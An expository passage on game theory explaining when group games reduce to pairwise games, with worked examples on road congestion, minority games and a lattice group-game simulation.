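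A group game has the same incentives as a set of two-player games between every pair of members when each additional person who joins changes the incentive to join by the same amount. The ordinary public goods game meets this condition because contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally. A person's net gain from contributing is the same however many others contribute, so κ is zero for every pair. The well does not meet the condition, because the first other person to join raises the incentive by 4 and the second lowers it by 4.

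### Crowded roads and minority sides

Szabó and Borsos list congestion games among the potential games. In these games, players choose among roads or other facilities that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. Suppose ten commuters choose between a motorway that always takes 25 minutes and a short road that takes 10 minutes plus 2 for each car on it. Taking the short road saves 13 minutes if nobody else is on it and 2 minutes less for each other car. Seven commuters therefore use it and take 24 minutes each, since an eighth would take 26.

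Because the steps are equal, the commuters have the same incentives as if each pair played a game with 4κ = −2. They gain by choosing different roads, but the ten journeys take 243 minutes in total at equilibrium, compared with 222 if only four commuters used the short road. Each driver who joins that road adds 2 minutes to everyone else's journey on it and has no incentive to consider this delay.

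In a minority game, an odd number of people choose between two sides, and those on the smaller side win 1 point. If 101 people split 50 to 51, a member of the larger side gains nothing by switching, because her new side becomes the larger one. The gain from joining one side rather than the other is 1 if fewer than 50 of the other 100 people are on it, 0 if exactly 50 are, and −1 if more than 50 are. The gain doesn't change by the same amount with each additional person, so the game is not a set of pair games. At least 51 people must lose, and any of them can switch sides without losing points.

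Szabó and Király found similar indifference in a group game on a square lattice. Each player forms a group with her four neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on each of them, five groups in all. Everyone in a group earns 1 if two or three of its five members play B, and nothing otherwise. Stripes of A and B give every player the maximum of 5, but so do many other patterns. In simulations with K = 0.1, players earned an average of 4.9999 but formed an irregular labyrinth rather than stripes. As the noise approached zero, about 8 per cent of players could still switch without changing their payoff, which kept the pattern moving. Neither strategy gained a majority at any noise level.
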